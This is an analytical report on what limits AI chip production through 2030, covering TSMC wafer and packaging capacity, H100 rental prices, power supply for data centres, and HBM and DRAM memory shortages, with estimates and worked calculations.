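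The mix of chips offers another explanation, because the minimum rule assumes that every gigawatt needs the same inputs. Rubin needs N3 wafers and CoWoS. Blackwell needs 5-nanometre wafers and CoWoS. A rough calculation for 2026 shows the effect:

- AI's 0.9 million N3 wafers make about 16.5 gigawatts of chips, if all of them need the same amounts as Rubin. Packaging those chips takes about 530,000 CoWoS wafers.
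- TSMC's lines can process about 1.02 million CoWoS wafers in the year, which leaves 490,000 for Blackwell.
- A gigawatt of Blackwell, with its larger number of GPUs, takes about 49,000 CoWoS wafers if the packages are about the same size as Rubin's, so the remainder is enough for another 10 gigawatts.

The total of 26 or 27 gigawatts is within Patel's range of 20 to 30 for the year. In this situation, packaging and N3 wafers both limit output. With more packaging, Nvidia could make more Blackwell chips, provided TSMC has the 5-nanometre wafers. With more N3 wafers, Nvidia could replace some Blackwell chips with Rubin, which provides more gigawatts per CoWoS wafer. Wei's two statements are then both correct, and there is no single bottleneck until Blackwell production ends.

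### Margins and order books

A shortage normally raises the scarce input's price and the supplier's profit margin. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 59.5% a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. This is weak evidence of scarcity, because TSMC attributed the second-quarter rise in its margin mainly to lower costs and fuller factories, and factories can be full without a shortage of capacity.

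TSMC also chooses to charge less than its customers would pay. Wei said that customers couldn't survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase, and joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. Instead of raising prices until demand falls, TSMC decides how many wafers each customer gets. Much of the gap between TSMC's margin and the memory company's comes from how they set prices, so the gap alone doesn't show that memory was far scarcer than wafers. Margins are more useful for tracking scarcity at one supplier over time than for comparing it between two.

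Order books tend to exaggerate a shortage. Wei said he believes each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans for aggressive growth and they can't all achieve it. TSMC therefore reduces the total before deciding how much to build. Forecasters should do the same with any shortage measured as orders minus supply, especially when the number comes from a company that wants investors to expect growth.

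### What it costs to rent an H100

Rental prices measure how scarce working AI chips are overall. Patel estimates that owning and running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the chip, its share of the data centre and the cost of borrowing. By early 2026 he had seen AI companies sign two- to three-year rental contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. At that top price, the owner's gross margin is about 42%.

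These prices are surprising because the H100 was then more than three years old. If Nvidia could meet all demand for new chips, an H100 would be worth only what it costs to do the same work on newer hardware. Patel puts that value at about $2 an hour in 2024, $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. When new chips are scarce, buyers can't switch to them, so the price depends on how much revenue an H100 can generate. Better models have raised that revenue because the same chip can now produce more and better text. The difference between $1 and $2.40 is therefore a rough measure of scarcity, although the $1 is a modelled figure, not an observed price.

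Rents have risen further since then. In August, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) that H100 rents had risen from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3, according to the data firm Silicon Data. Rents for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, had risen from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. On 1 October, Nebius, which rents out GPUs, raised its H100 price for customers without a long-term contract from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

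The size of the rise is uncertain because two reports of the same data disagree. In late October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published rental data from the firm Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* says H100 rents had risen 35% since January, but iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) says 54%. iXBT's figures range from 9% for the oldest GPU to 143% for the H200. Asianet Newsable also gives 9% and 143%, but as the amounts by which rents exceed a normal depreciation schedule, so iXBT may have confused the two measures. If the starting price was just under $2, the two increases would bring it to roughly $2.60 to $3.10, which fits Silicon Data's figure.

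Rents also moved less smoothly over the year than the totals suggest. Ornn's H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter and started to recover only in April and May. But SemiAnalysis reported in March that short-term rents were still rising. The two may have been tracking different parts of the market. Patel says that over 98% of the computing capacity at CoreWeave, one of the largest GPU rental companies, is on contracts longer than three years. If other firms are similar, short-term rents come from a small part of the market, and a few large customers can change them substantially.

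We can't tell from rental prices which input is scarce, because a shortage of wafers, memory or electricity would raise the rent on an H100, and so would a jump in demand with supply unchanged. But rental prices do help predict how many old chips will be retired. Even the six-year-old A100 costs slightly more to rent than it did in January. As long as that holds, operators have little reason to switch off old chips, so retirements will probably reduce the installed base only slightly in the next year or two.

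### The diagnosis in late 2026

TSMC's October statements indicated that advanced wafers were in shortest supply, with packaging close behind. Management said that demand for AI chips remained far above what TSMC could supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). Management sounded calmer about packaging than it had in July. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, said that CoWoS demand was still strong and that TSMC would ensure enough capacity, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Since this is only a promise, it is too early to conclude that packaging has stopped limiting output.

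TSMC's new investments support the same conclusion. It announced another N3 fab, in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028, and it expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. If enough phone chips move to 2-nanometre, the extra capacity there could ease the N3 shortage sooner than the new fab. For the worked example, it is reasonable to infer that N3 wafers and CoWoS together limit 2026 output to between 20 and 30 gigawatts. Memory is also very scarce, and the evidence so far doesn't rule it out as the tighter limit.

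Power is the hardest input to judge from TSMC's statements. In January, management said that wafers, not electricity, were the main bottleneck for AI, according to the summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC has since sent teams to the United States to look at data centre construction and power supply, and Wei said in October that the cloud companies were ready, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). TSMC has a strong reason to get this right, because chips left in storage would soon mean fewer orders. But the cloud companies it visited want as many chips as they can get, so they have good reason to seem ready. Patel said in March that delays at data centres had kept several of them, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, from delivering all the capacity they had promised. A power shortage would show up as finished AI chips waiting in warehouses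 for a building with power, the same kind of sign that identified packaging as the scarce input in 2023.

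## Electricity and data centres: a limit that can be worked around, at a cost

A gigawatt of AI chips needs about 1.25 gigawatts of power at the site. The generating capacity behind it has to be larger still, because power plants break down, need maintenance and must cover the hours of highest demand. Patel takes his allowances from PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the Northeast. PJM aims for about 20% more capacity than peak demand, and its planners assume that turbines run at 90% of their rated output. For 50 gigawatts of AI chips, this gives

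$$\frac{50 \times 1.25 \times 1.2}{0.9} \approx 83 \text{ GW of generating capacity}$$

Losses raise the 50 gigawatts to 62.5, the reserve raises that to 75, and the allowance for turbines raises it to 83. The last step may count some breakdowns twice, because PJM keeps its reserve partly to cover plants that fail, so 75 to 83 gigawatts is a fair range for chips on the grid.

Data centres that generate their own power need at least as much generating capacity as those supplied by the grid, because they can't draw on spare power plants elsewhere. OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, will run 1.4 gigawatts of chips on more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each, or about 1.5 gigawatts of engines per gigawatt of chips. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico plans 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells for 1.3 gigawatts of chips, a ratio of 1.9. At these ratios, 50 gigawatts of chips would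 need 76 to 94 gigawatts of on-site generators.

### Ways around the grid

Patel expects power to be difficult and expensive, but not to limit AI for long. The cheapest new gas power comes from combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of a large gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam. The main makers of the large turbines are GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, though Doosan Enerbility of South Korea now sells them too and has a 1.9-gigawatt order for xAI. Patel's interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three main makers could produce 60 gigawatts of turbines a year, and Patel didn't dispute it. Even if AI companies bought them all, that would support only 36 to 40 gigawatts of chips a year, so his argument depends on alternatives to these turbines.

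Three of them burn gas in smaller machines. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, industrial turbines are similar machines designed for use on the ground, and reciprocating engines work like very large car engines. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, give costs and lead times for all three:

| | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for equipment | Installation |
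|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant | about $1,500 | 3–4 years or more | about 2 years |
| Aeroderivative turbines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months, 12 for small ones | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months, less if used | weeks for small units |
| Reciprocating engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | up to 10 months for the larger type |

(The combined-cycle cost is the interviewer's figure.) These waits are from December 2025, and turbines have since become harder to get. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, report that turbine makers have no free delivery slots until after 2030. Buyers have switched to reciprocating engines, which utilities rarely want. One engine maker, INNIO, plans to expand from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. Twenty-two manufacturers now have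 large off-grid orders from data centres, up from 12 a year earlier.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it. They cost somewhat more than combined-cycle plants, according to Patel, but crews can install them in weeks. Solar panels with batteries need no gas, but they are hard to run without a grid. In a short circuit, an engine or turbine delivers five to ten times its rated current, which trips the breaker. Solar panels, batteries and fuel cells deliver at most about twice their rated current, so an ordinary breaker may not react.

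Patel thinks AI companies could pay as much as $3,500 per kilowatt, because electricity is a small part of what a chip costs to run. If the price of power doubled, an H100 that costs $1.40 an hour would cost about $1.50, so electricity is about 7% of the current total.

On-site power may already cost close to his upper figure. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for one gigawatt of off-grid chips costs about $5 billion, or $2,600 to $3,300 per kilowatt of generators at the ratios above. They also estimate that an AI company can earn $100 billion a year from selling the output of one gigawatt, enough to pay for the plant in 20 days. That revenue estimate is close to a best case. Pandey and colleagues estimate that renting out a gigawatt brings in $10–12 billion a year, so for a cloud company the plant costs five to six months of revenue. The company would lose about as much revenue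 by waiting six months for a grid connection.

The grid also has unused capacity for most of the year, because utilities build for the hottest days, when demand is 10 to 20% above normal. Patel estimates that covering those hours with batteries or rarely used gas plants would free about 20% of the US grid, or 200 gigawatts, for data centres. He says the regulation is difficult. Texas has begun to address this with rules that took effect in July 2026. One lets a data centre connect at full size before new power lines are finished if it allows the grid operator to cut its supply when the lines are overloaded.

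### Why sites still wait for power

Builders can put up a data centre faster than a utility can connect it. According to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, xAI installed about 200 megawatts of cooling in six months, work that took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. But construction is only the last stage of a process that can take more than four years from buying land to opening.

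*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the US grid gains barely 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year, rising to 20 or more by 2030. Solar farms and batteries will each add more than 20 gigawatts of rated capacity a year, but planners count only a small part of this as dependable, because solar output fades before the evening peak and most batteries run down within four hours. New gas plants will add less than 10 gigawatts a year in 2026 and 2027. Even if data centres took all 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity, they could power only 12 gigawatts of chips.

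Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the grid's spare capacity, already close to zero, to turn negative by 2027. PJM's auction for 2027–28 left it with a reserve of 14.4% instead of 20%, about 6.5 gigawatts short. The shortage occurs at peak demand, while Patel's 200 gigawatts of unused capacity is available at other times, so the two figures are consistent. A data centre that can't reduce its demand at the peak gets no benefit from the unused capacity.

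Equipment adds to the delay. The large transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Utilities may promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

Generating power on site avoids the queue for a grid connection but requires an air permit and a gas supply. US rules require a long review for most gas plants that could emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. With good emission controls, a plant running constantly reaches that threshold at about 260 megawatts, so a plant serving a gigawatt of chips would emit nearly five times the threshold amount.

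Project Jupiter ran into both problems. Its developers split the site into two turbine plants, each designed to stay just under 250 tons, and New Mexico's regulator objected that limits so close to the threshold couldn't be enforced. The developers switched to fuel cells in April 2026, but in August the state's supreme court suspended the permit process. The gas pipeline also missed its contractual date of 15 August, and its route had still not been approved by then.

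Labour may be the hardest shortage to solve with money, and Patel calls it a "humongous constraint". The 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers, so building 100 gigawatts the same way would take about 400,000. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. The main remedy is to assemble electrical and cooling systems in factories, which they say cuts on-site work by about 63%.

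Local opposition is growing too. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* reports that opponents blocked more than 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first months of 2026. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reply that most blocked projects were at an early stage, with no equipment ordered. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums on data centres. Maine came closest to a statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it, and the state has less than 5 megawatts of data centre capacity planned.

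### How much of the 2026 capacity is late

Sightline Climate, a firm that tracks energy projects, said that 30 to 50% of the data centres planned for 2026 would be late. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline based this on a February count of 140 large projects due that year, totalling at least 16 gigawatts, of which only 5 gigawatts were under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline also found that 26% of the projects due in 2025 were late.

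Sightline had found nine data centre cancellations in total, but after Bloomberg used Sightline's data in April, other outlets soon reported that half of US data centres were cancelled or delayed.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's sample is the problem. It covers projects announced since January 2024, so it includes many recent proposals from inexperienced developers and misses older ones that are closer to opening. Using satellite images, Knuhtsen and colleagues count more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States for the two largest cloud companies alone. SemiAnalysis says its forecast for the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% in six months for sites that cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they lease. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it has a reason to defend the numbers.

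Chip supply can partly check Sightline's estimate that 30 to 50% of the 16 gigawatts of data centre capacity planned for 2026 will be delayed. With delays on that scale, only 8 to 11 gigawatts would open that year, while chipmakers are producing enough chips for 20 to 30. More than half of the year's chips would have no data centre to run in, and cloud companies would have been unlikely to ask TSMC for more in October, as they did. Sightline's percentage may be right for the projects it tracks, but it can't apply to the world's total.

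### Where the two sides disagree

Many analysts still describe power as the main limit, including DIGITIMES in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (June 2026) and Roland Berger in *Power, not GPUs, is the limiting factor for AI data centers* (2026). But DIGITIMES also reports that the question at June's trade shows was whether electricity would arrive on time, not whether enough existed, and that developers were turning to on-site generation. Patel describes the same situation. A late connection delays one site, but it reduces the world's total computing capacity only if the chips can't go somewhere else.

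Sources disagree partly because they describe different regions. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the most binding constraint on computing in the United States. In 2025, Anthropic warned that the US energy system wasn't equipped to supply the 50 gigawatts or more that it expected American AI to need by 2028. Both claims cover only the United States, but Patel says that more than 70% of AI data centres are there, so other countries could make up only part of a large American shortfall.

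The two sides are also talking about different years. Patel's forecast of hundreds of gigawatts from engines, turbines and fuel cells is for the end of the decade. At the end of 2026, on-site plants will power only about 3 gigawatts of chips in the United States. Power may be scarcest in 2027, when the grid runs out of spare capacity and much of the equipment for on-site plants is still on order.

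Their one factual disagreement is about how quickly those orders will become working power plants. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site AI power, enough for 40 to 49 gigawatts of chips. Some orders belong to projects that will fail, and even specialists struggle to predict dates. In June, SemiAnalysis expected Project Jupiter to get its first power in 2029, but in September it expected the first gas in April or May 2027.

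### The power ceiling from 2026 to 2030

The most useful forecast, by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, covers only the United States. They expect data centres there to add 21 gigawatts in 2026 and 84 in 2030. Annual additions would grow about 41% a year at a steady pace. The table converts these figures into gigawatts of AI chips worldwide, rounded to the nearest five.

| Power ceiling, GW of new AI chips a year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
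|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Central | 25 | 35 | 50 | 70 | 95 |
| High | 30 | 40 | 60 | 85 | 120 |

In the central row, the forecast is taken as power supplied to the site, so it is divided by 1.25 to account for losses and by 0.7 to add the rest of the world. In the high row, it is taken as power drawn by the chips, which fits Patel's figure of about 20 gigawatts for the United States in 2026.

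For 2026, the low row uses the bottom of Patel's global range. After that, it assumes data centres get two-thirds of the grid's new dependable capacity and on-site suppliers deliver only the 75 gigawatts already ordered, spread evenly from 2027 to 2030. The on-site assumption is pessimistic, because buyers ordered about 20 of the 75 gigawatts in a single quarter and engines ordered in 2028 could still arrive by 2030.

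Builders can't exceed the ceiling, so a forecast of what they will build is, strictly, a minimum for it. But the central row depends on one firm's model and, in its later years, on equipment that nobody has ordered yet. It is also well above other forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, so the central row would roughly double it in 2026. By 2030, the row adds about 340 gigawatts of power at the site. Gartner expects the capacity of all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, to grow by 158 gigawatts by then, from 132 to 290, according to TechRadar's *Could data center growth halt by 2030?*. That is close to the 169 gigawatts that the low row implies. TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) forecasts only a little over 100 gigawatts in five years.

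These lower forecasts may reflect weaker demand or fewer chips as much as a power shortage. But Gartner (2026) says the grid won't be able to supply the data centres planned for 2030. The central values for 2029 and 2030 are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Delays of a year matter less than they seem to, because late sites still open and add to the next year's total. If additions grow by 41% a year and half of them always arrive a year late, each year's total falls by about 15%:

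$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{1.41} \approx 0.85$$

### How power could become the limit again

Whether power limits AI later in the decade depends largely on how many chips the industry can make. Haubert (2026), in *The Binding Constraint*, reports a forecast of 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Even the low estimate of the power ceiling would be enough for 25 gigawatts. Patel thinks chipmakers could reach about 200 gigawatts a year by then. Powering those chips would take 300 to 380 gigawatts of new generating capacity in a single year, far more than the table's high row.

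Patel's own figures for power don't clearly cover this. The hundreds of gigawatts he expects from engines, turbines and fuel cells are the total built by the end of the decade, and the 200 gigawatts of unused grid capacity can be claimed only once. Together they might support chip production at that rate for a year or two. After that, suppliers would have to build at several times today's pace.

Manufacturers would have some warning, because a fab takes two to three years to build and engines take 15 to 24 months to arrive. A manufacturer that responds when chipmakers start a new fab could be ready in time, but it would first have to trust that the demand is real, and speculation makes that harder. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator had received requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record peak demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of those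 requests unlikely to be built. Speculators have also put down deposits on turbines without having a site for them.

If power became the limit again, finished chips would pile up in warehouses. On-site power would probably grow much more slowly than Holbrook and colleagues expect; they expect it to at least double each year from 3 gigawatts in 2026. Prices for early turbine deliveries would also rise. In one recent sale, a buyer paid 16% more than the original price for a delivery slot, or 46% more with all costs included.

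Satellite images can show whether a particular site is late. In September 2025, the developer of a 50-megawatt building for Nebius in New Jersey said it was about to deliver the full facility. Images from mid-December showed workers still installing half of the chillers, so only about 25 megawatts could have been running.

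## Memory: why AI chips absorb so much of the world's DRAM

Memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 52% of component spending on the four leading designers' chips in early 2024 and 63% in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13 to 14%. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. The shares are uncertain because companies keep their prices secret and Epoch AI has to estimate them. If only the HBM price is wrong, the share was 48 to 56% in early 2024 and 60 to 67% in late 2025, which is still a clear rise. The ranges overlap only if the other components' prices are also wrong, in the opposite direction.

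These shares leave out the ordinary DRAM in AI servers, and they predate the steepest price rises. In March 2026, Patel agreed that about 30% of big technology companies' capital spending for the year was going to memory. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put the share at 47% for 2026, counting flash storage as well as DRAM, and forecast 68% for 2027. The 2027 forecast is probably too high. TrendForce also expects total capital spending to rise by 50% that year, so for both forecasts to hold, cloud companies would have to spend 9% less than in 2026 on everything else, including processors, buildings and power.

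### How memory makers build HBM

An HBM4 stack, the kind in Nvidia's Rubin, normally has twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die that passes data to and from the processor. The maker etches thousands of holes through each die, fills them with metal, grinds the die down to a few hundredths of a millimetre and bonds it to the one below. The metal-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, let a stack transfer 2,048 bits at once.

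HBM's wafer penalty is the ratio of its wafer area per bit to that of ordinary DRAM. After the rise from about three to almost four with HBM4, Chiam and colleagues expect a further increase with its successor, HBM4E. Two things cause the penalty. The vias and the wide interface take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells, and more dies go to waste:

$$k = \frac{d_o}{d_h} \times \frac{y_o}{y_h}$$

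Here $k$ is the wafer penalty, $d$ is the number of bits per square millimetre of die, and $y$ is the share of dies that end up in working products, for ordinary DRAM ($o$) and HBM ($h$). If 90% of ordinary dies and 65% of HBM dies survive, HBM's greater waste multiplies the wafer area needed per bit by about 1.4. Its lower density must then contribute a factor of 2.2 if the total penalty is three, or 2.9 if it is four. HBM4 has twice as many data lines as the previous generation, which probably explains part of the increase in the penalty.

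Taller stacks waste more because one bad bond can ruin every die in the stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of twelve-die stacks work. Lowering that rate to 98% cuts the share to 78%. Higher speeds add to the losses, and Chiam and colleagues report that memory makers found it hard to reach the speed Nvidia wanted, about 11 billion bits a second on each data line, at acceptable yields. They also report that Micron was behind its two rivals in March. By October, SK Hynix described its HBM4 yields as fairly stable, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*.

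Because of the penalty, HBM takes a larger share of DRAM wafers than of DRAM bits. The figures from Chiam and colleagues imply HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026, or 9% of all DRAM bits. At a penalty of three to four, this takes 22 to 28% of the wafers. KB Securities, a Korean broker, puts the share at 32% in Asianet Newsable's *Samsung to Triple DRAM Capital Expenditure Amid Rising AI Demand*.

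### More memory in every chip

An AI chip needs memory for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users, so models that reason at length over long documents need much more memory.

Designers have therefore put more HBM on each chip. Nvidia's increase of 50% from the first Blackwell chips to Rubin is typical. AMD is adding 50% with its next generation, and Google and Amazon are moving from stacks of eight dies to stacks of twelve. These increases multiply with the number of chips sold. If designers sell 30% more chips, each with 50% more HBM, while the wafer penalty rises from three to four, the wafers needed for HBM grow to

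$$1.3 \times 1.5 \times \frac{4}{3} = 2.6$$

times the original number.

Designers can also reduce the memory in each GPU. In October, IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* reported that Nvidia was considering eight-die stacks for Rubin Ultra instead of twelve. Each GPU would have a third less HBM, so the same supply of dies would be enough for 50% more GPUs. A gigawatt of Rubin Ultra would need about 205,000 DRAM wafers instead of 280,000.

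This is the best evidence so far that HBM could limit AI chip output in 2027. If N3 wafers were scarcer than HBM, Nvidia couldn't make more GPUs by putting less memory on each one. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董) reports that SK Hynix's management gave the same explanation on its October earnings call, saying that customers wanted more stacks from a limited supply so that they could build more accelerators. SK Hynix has an interest in this explanation, since the alternative is that customers are balking at the price. But IT之家 reports that shorter stacks would cost 10 to 20% more per gigabit in 2027, because fewer memory dies share each base die. The saving in wafers may be smaller than a third, because SK Hynix expects each HBM4E die to hold more bits.

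### Why makers were slow to expand

In 2023, Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix lost a combined 22 trillion won, about $15 billion, according to The Korea Herald. They had expanded during the pandemic, and then demand collapsed. Patel says memory makers as a result built no new fabs for three to four years, so they had nowhere to install more tools when AI demand arrived.

A lack of money no longer holds memory makers back. SK Hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won for the third quarter of 2026, nearly four times the combined loss for all of 2023, and an operating margin of 80%. Micron's gross margin was 87%, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*.

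Some of the remaining restraint is deliberate. Linda Sui, an analyst at Smart Analytics Global, told The Korea Herald that the shortage came mostly from limits on capacity but that "a rational profit strategy also plays a role". IDC (2026), a market-research firm, also describes the major producers as deliberately restraining supply. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the shortage comes from restraint, because a maker with no cleanroom space and a maker that prefers high prices both report full factories and slow growth.

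Long-term contracts shift some of the risk to customers, which should make manufacturers less cautious. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers, typically for five years, that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. 聯合新聞網's *美光：2027、2028年記憶體更缺* reports that Micron has 26 agreements worth at least $150 billion at minimum prices, backed by $32 billion in financial commitments from customers, mostly cash deposits. Micron is now spending more on construction, but most of the extra cleanroom space won't be ready until late 2028 or later.

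### Growth in wafers and growth in bits

Forecasts of DRAM capacity differ widely. Clark Tseng of SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, told The Korea Herald earlier in 2026 that capacity would grow only about 4.8% a year through 2030, while AI infrastructure spending by the four largest cloud companies would grow roughly 38% a year through 2028.

Later forecasts are much higher. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*, a September report from the research firm Counterpoint, Hwang (2026) expects capacity to rise by 50% over 2026 to 2028 and says the expansion has moved forward by more than six months. In *DRAM-Ausbaupläne im Detail*, Rißka describes a count of the expansion plans of Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and China's CXMT by an analyst at the investment research firm Citrini. Rißka also reports that SK Hynix thinks it can at most double its supply by 2030.

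| Forecast | Growth a year | 2030 capacity compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMI | 4.8% | 1.2 times |
| Counterpoint, to 2028 only | 14–22% | – |
| SK Hynix, upper limit | 19% | 2 times |
| Citrini analyst: 2.0 to 4.8 million wafers a month | 24% | 2.4 times |

Counterpoint's range depends on whether the 50% covers two years or three. The Citrini figure is probably too high because it is a theoretical maximum that includes every announced plan. In June, SEMI (2026) forecast that yearly spending on memory equipment would rise from over $50 billion in 2026 to nearly $80 billion by 2029, but that now looks too low because memory makers have since raised their budgets.

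These forecasts all count wafers, although customers buy memory by the bit. Each new manufacturing process fits more bits on a wafer, so supply can grow without new fabs. Asianet Newsable cites one broker that expects Samsung to make only 1.3% more DRAM wafers in 2027 and another that expects it to ship 21.6% more bits, so the gap between the two figures is approximate. The brokers it cites expect wafer growth of 11.9% at SK Hynix and 8.3% at Micron.

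Moving wafers to HBM works against these gains. If $h$ is the share of wafers used for HBM, the average wafer holds

$$1 - h + \frac{h}{k}$$

times as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. With a penalty of four, raising HBM's share from 32% to 45% lowers this average from 0.76 to 0.66, a loss of 13%. That could cancel a year of process improvements. Micron also says that each new process now adds fewer bits per wafer than before. KB Securities expects the world's bit shipments to grow by at most 20% in 2027, while demand grows by 26%.

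By one widely repeated estimate, supply will meet only about 60% of HBM demand by the end of 2027. *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* (Maruccia) attributes the estimate to analysts cited by Nikkei Asia. It also reports that makers need to raise output by 12% a year for two years to close the gap, while Counterpoint expected 7.5%. These figures can't all describe HBM, because two years of growth at 12% instead of 7.5% would add less than 9% to output, far too little to close a 40% gap. The growth rates probably refer to memory as a whole. They are also out of date, because Counterpoint has sharply raised its capacity forecast.

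SK Hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. That figure probably exaggerates the shortage, as customers' forecasts do at TSMC.

### Taking memory from phones and PCs

AI buyers have far more room to outbid others for DRAM than for N3 wafers, because HBM uses only a quarter to a third of DRAM wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% cut in shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free about 27.7 billion gigabits of DRAM in 2026, equal to 7% of all DRAM demand and nearly 80% of HBM demand.

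The 80% figure makes the gain look larger than it is, because the freed bits are ordinary DRAM. At a penalty of three to four, the same wafers would meet only 20 to 27% of HBM demand. With server memory included and a penalty of four, a gigawatt of Rubin needs the equivalent of

$$104 \times 4 + 276 \approx 690 \text{ million GB}$$

of ordinary DRAM. The 25% cut frees about 3.5 billion GB, enough for 5 gigawatts. A cut of 10% would be enough for 2 gigawatts, and a cut of 50%, which Chiam and colleagues call extreme, for 10.

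IDC forecast that shipments in 2026 would fall by 12.9% for phones and 11.3% for PCs. By the third quarter, both were already down about 20%, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. A full year of declines that large would free enough DRAM for about 4 gigawatts of AI chips. But Chiam and colleagues believe the makers had already planned for a decline of 10 to 15%, in which case much of that DRAM wouldn't be new supply for AI.

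Higher DRAM prices affect cheap phones the most. An iPhone has about 12 GB of DRAM, which Patel says used to cost Apple around $50 and cost about $150 by March. At the average price for the third quarter, the same amount would cost about $180. Makers of cheap phones have less profit to absorb the increase, and Patel's analysts had seen Xiaomi and Oppo halve their production of cheap and mid-range models. These models contain less memory than expensive ones, so halving total phone production by cutting them would free less than half of the DRAM used in phones.

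Patel also says that consumer devices use more than half of all memory, but his firm's figures imply about 28% of DRAM, since a 25% cut in consumer use frees 7% of the total. His higher number may include flash storage, and phones and PCs use a larger share of flash than of DRAM. The lower figure is safer for DRAM.

### Using ordinary DRAM in accelerators

If accelerators could run on ordinary DRAM, the wafer penalty would disappear. The problem is how fast the processor could read the data. Memory connections leave a chip along its edges, and one HBM4 stack takes up 11 to 13 mm of edge. At 10 billion transfers a second, it delivers

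$$\frac{2{,}048 \times 10 \times 10^9}{8} \approx 2.56 \text{ TB/s}$$

Patel estimates that ordinary DRAM could fit 64 to 128 data lines into the same space, at about 8 billion transfers a second:

$$\frac{64 \times 8 \times 10^9}{8} = 64 \text{ GB/s} \qquad \frac{128 \times 8 \times 10^9}{8} = 128 \text{ GB/s}$$

HBM is therefore 20 to 40 times as fast. To produce a piece of text, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory. Reading 100 GB takes about 5 milliseconds with eight HBM4 stacks. With ordinary DRAM along the same edges, it would take 100 to 200 milliseconds, and the processor would be idle for most of that time. Serving more users with each reading of the weights would only partly help, because every user adds a KV cache that the processor must also read.

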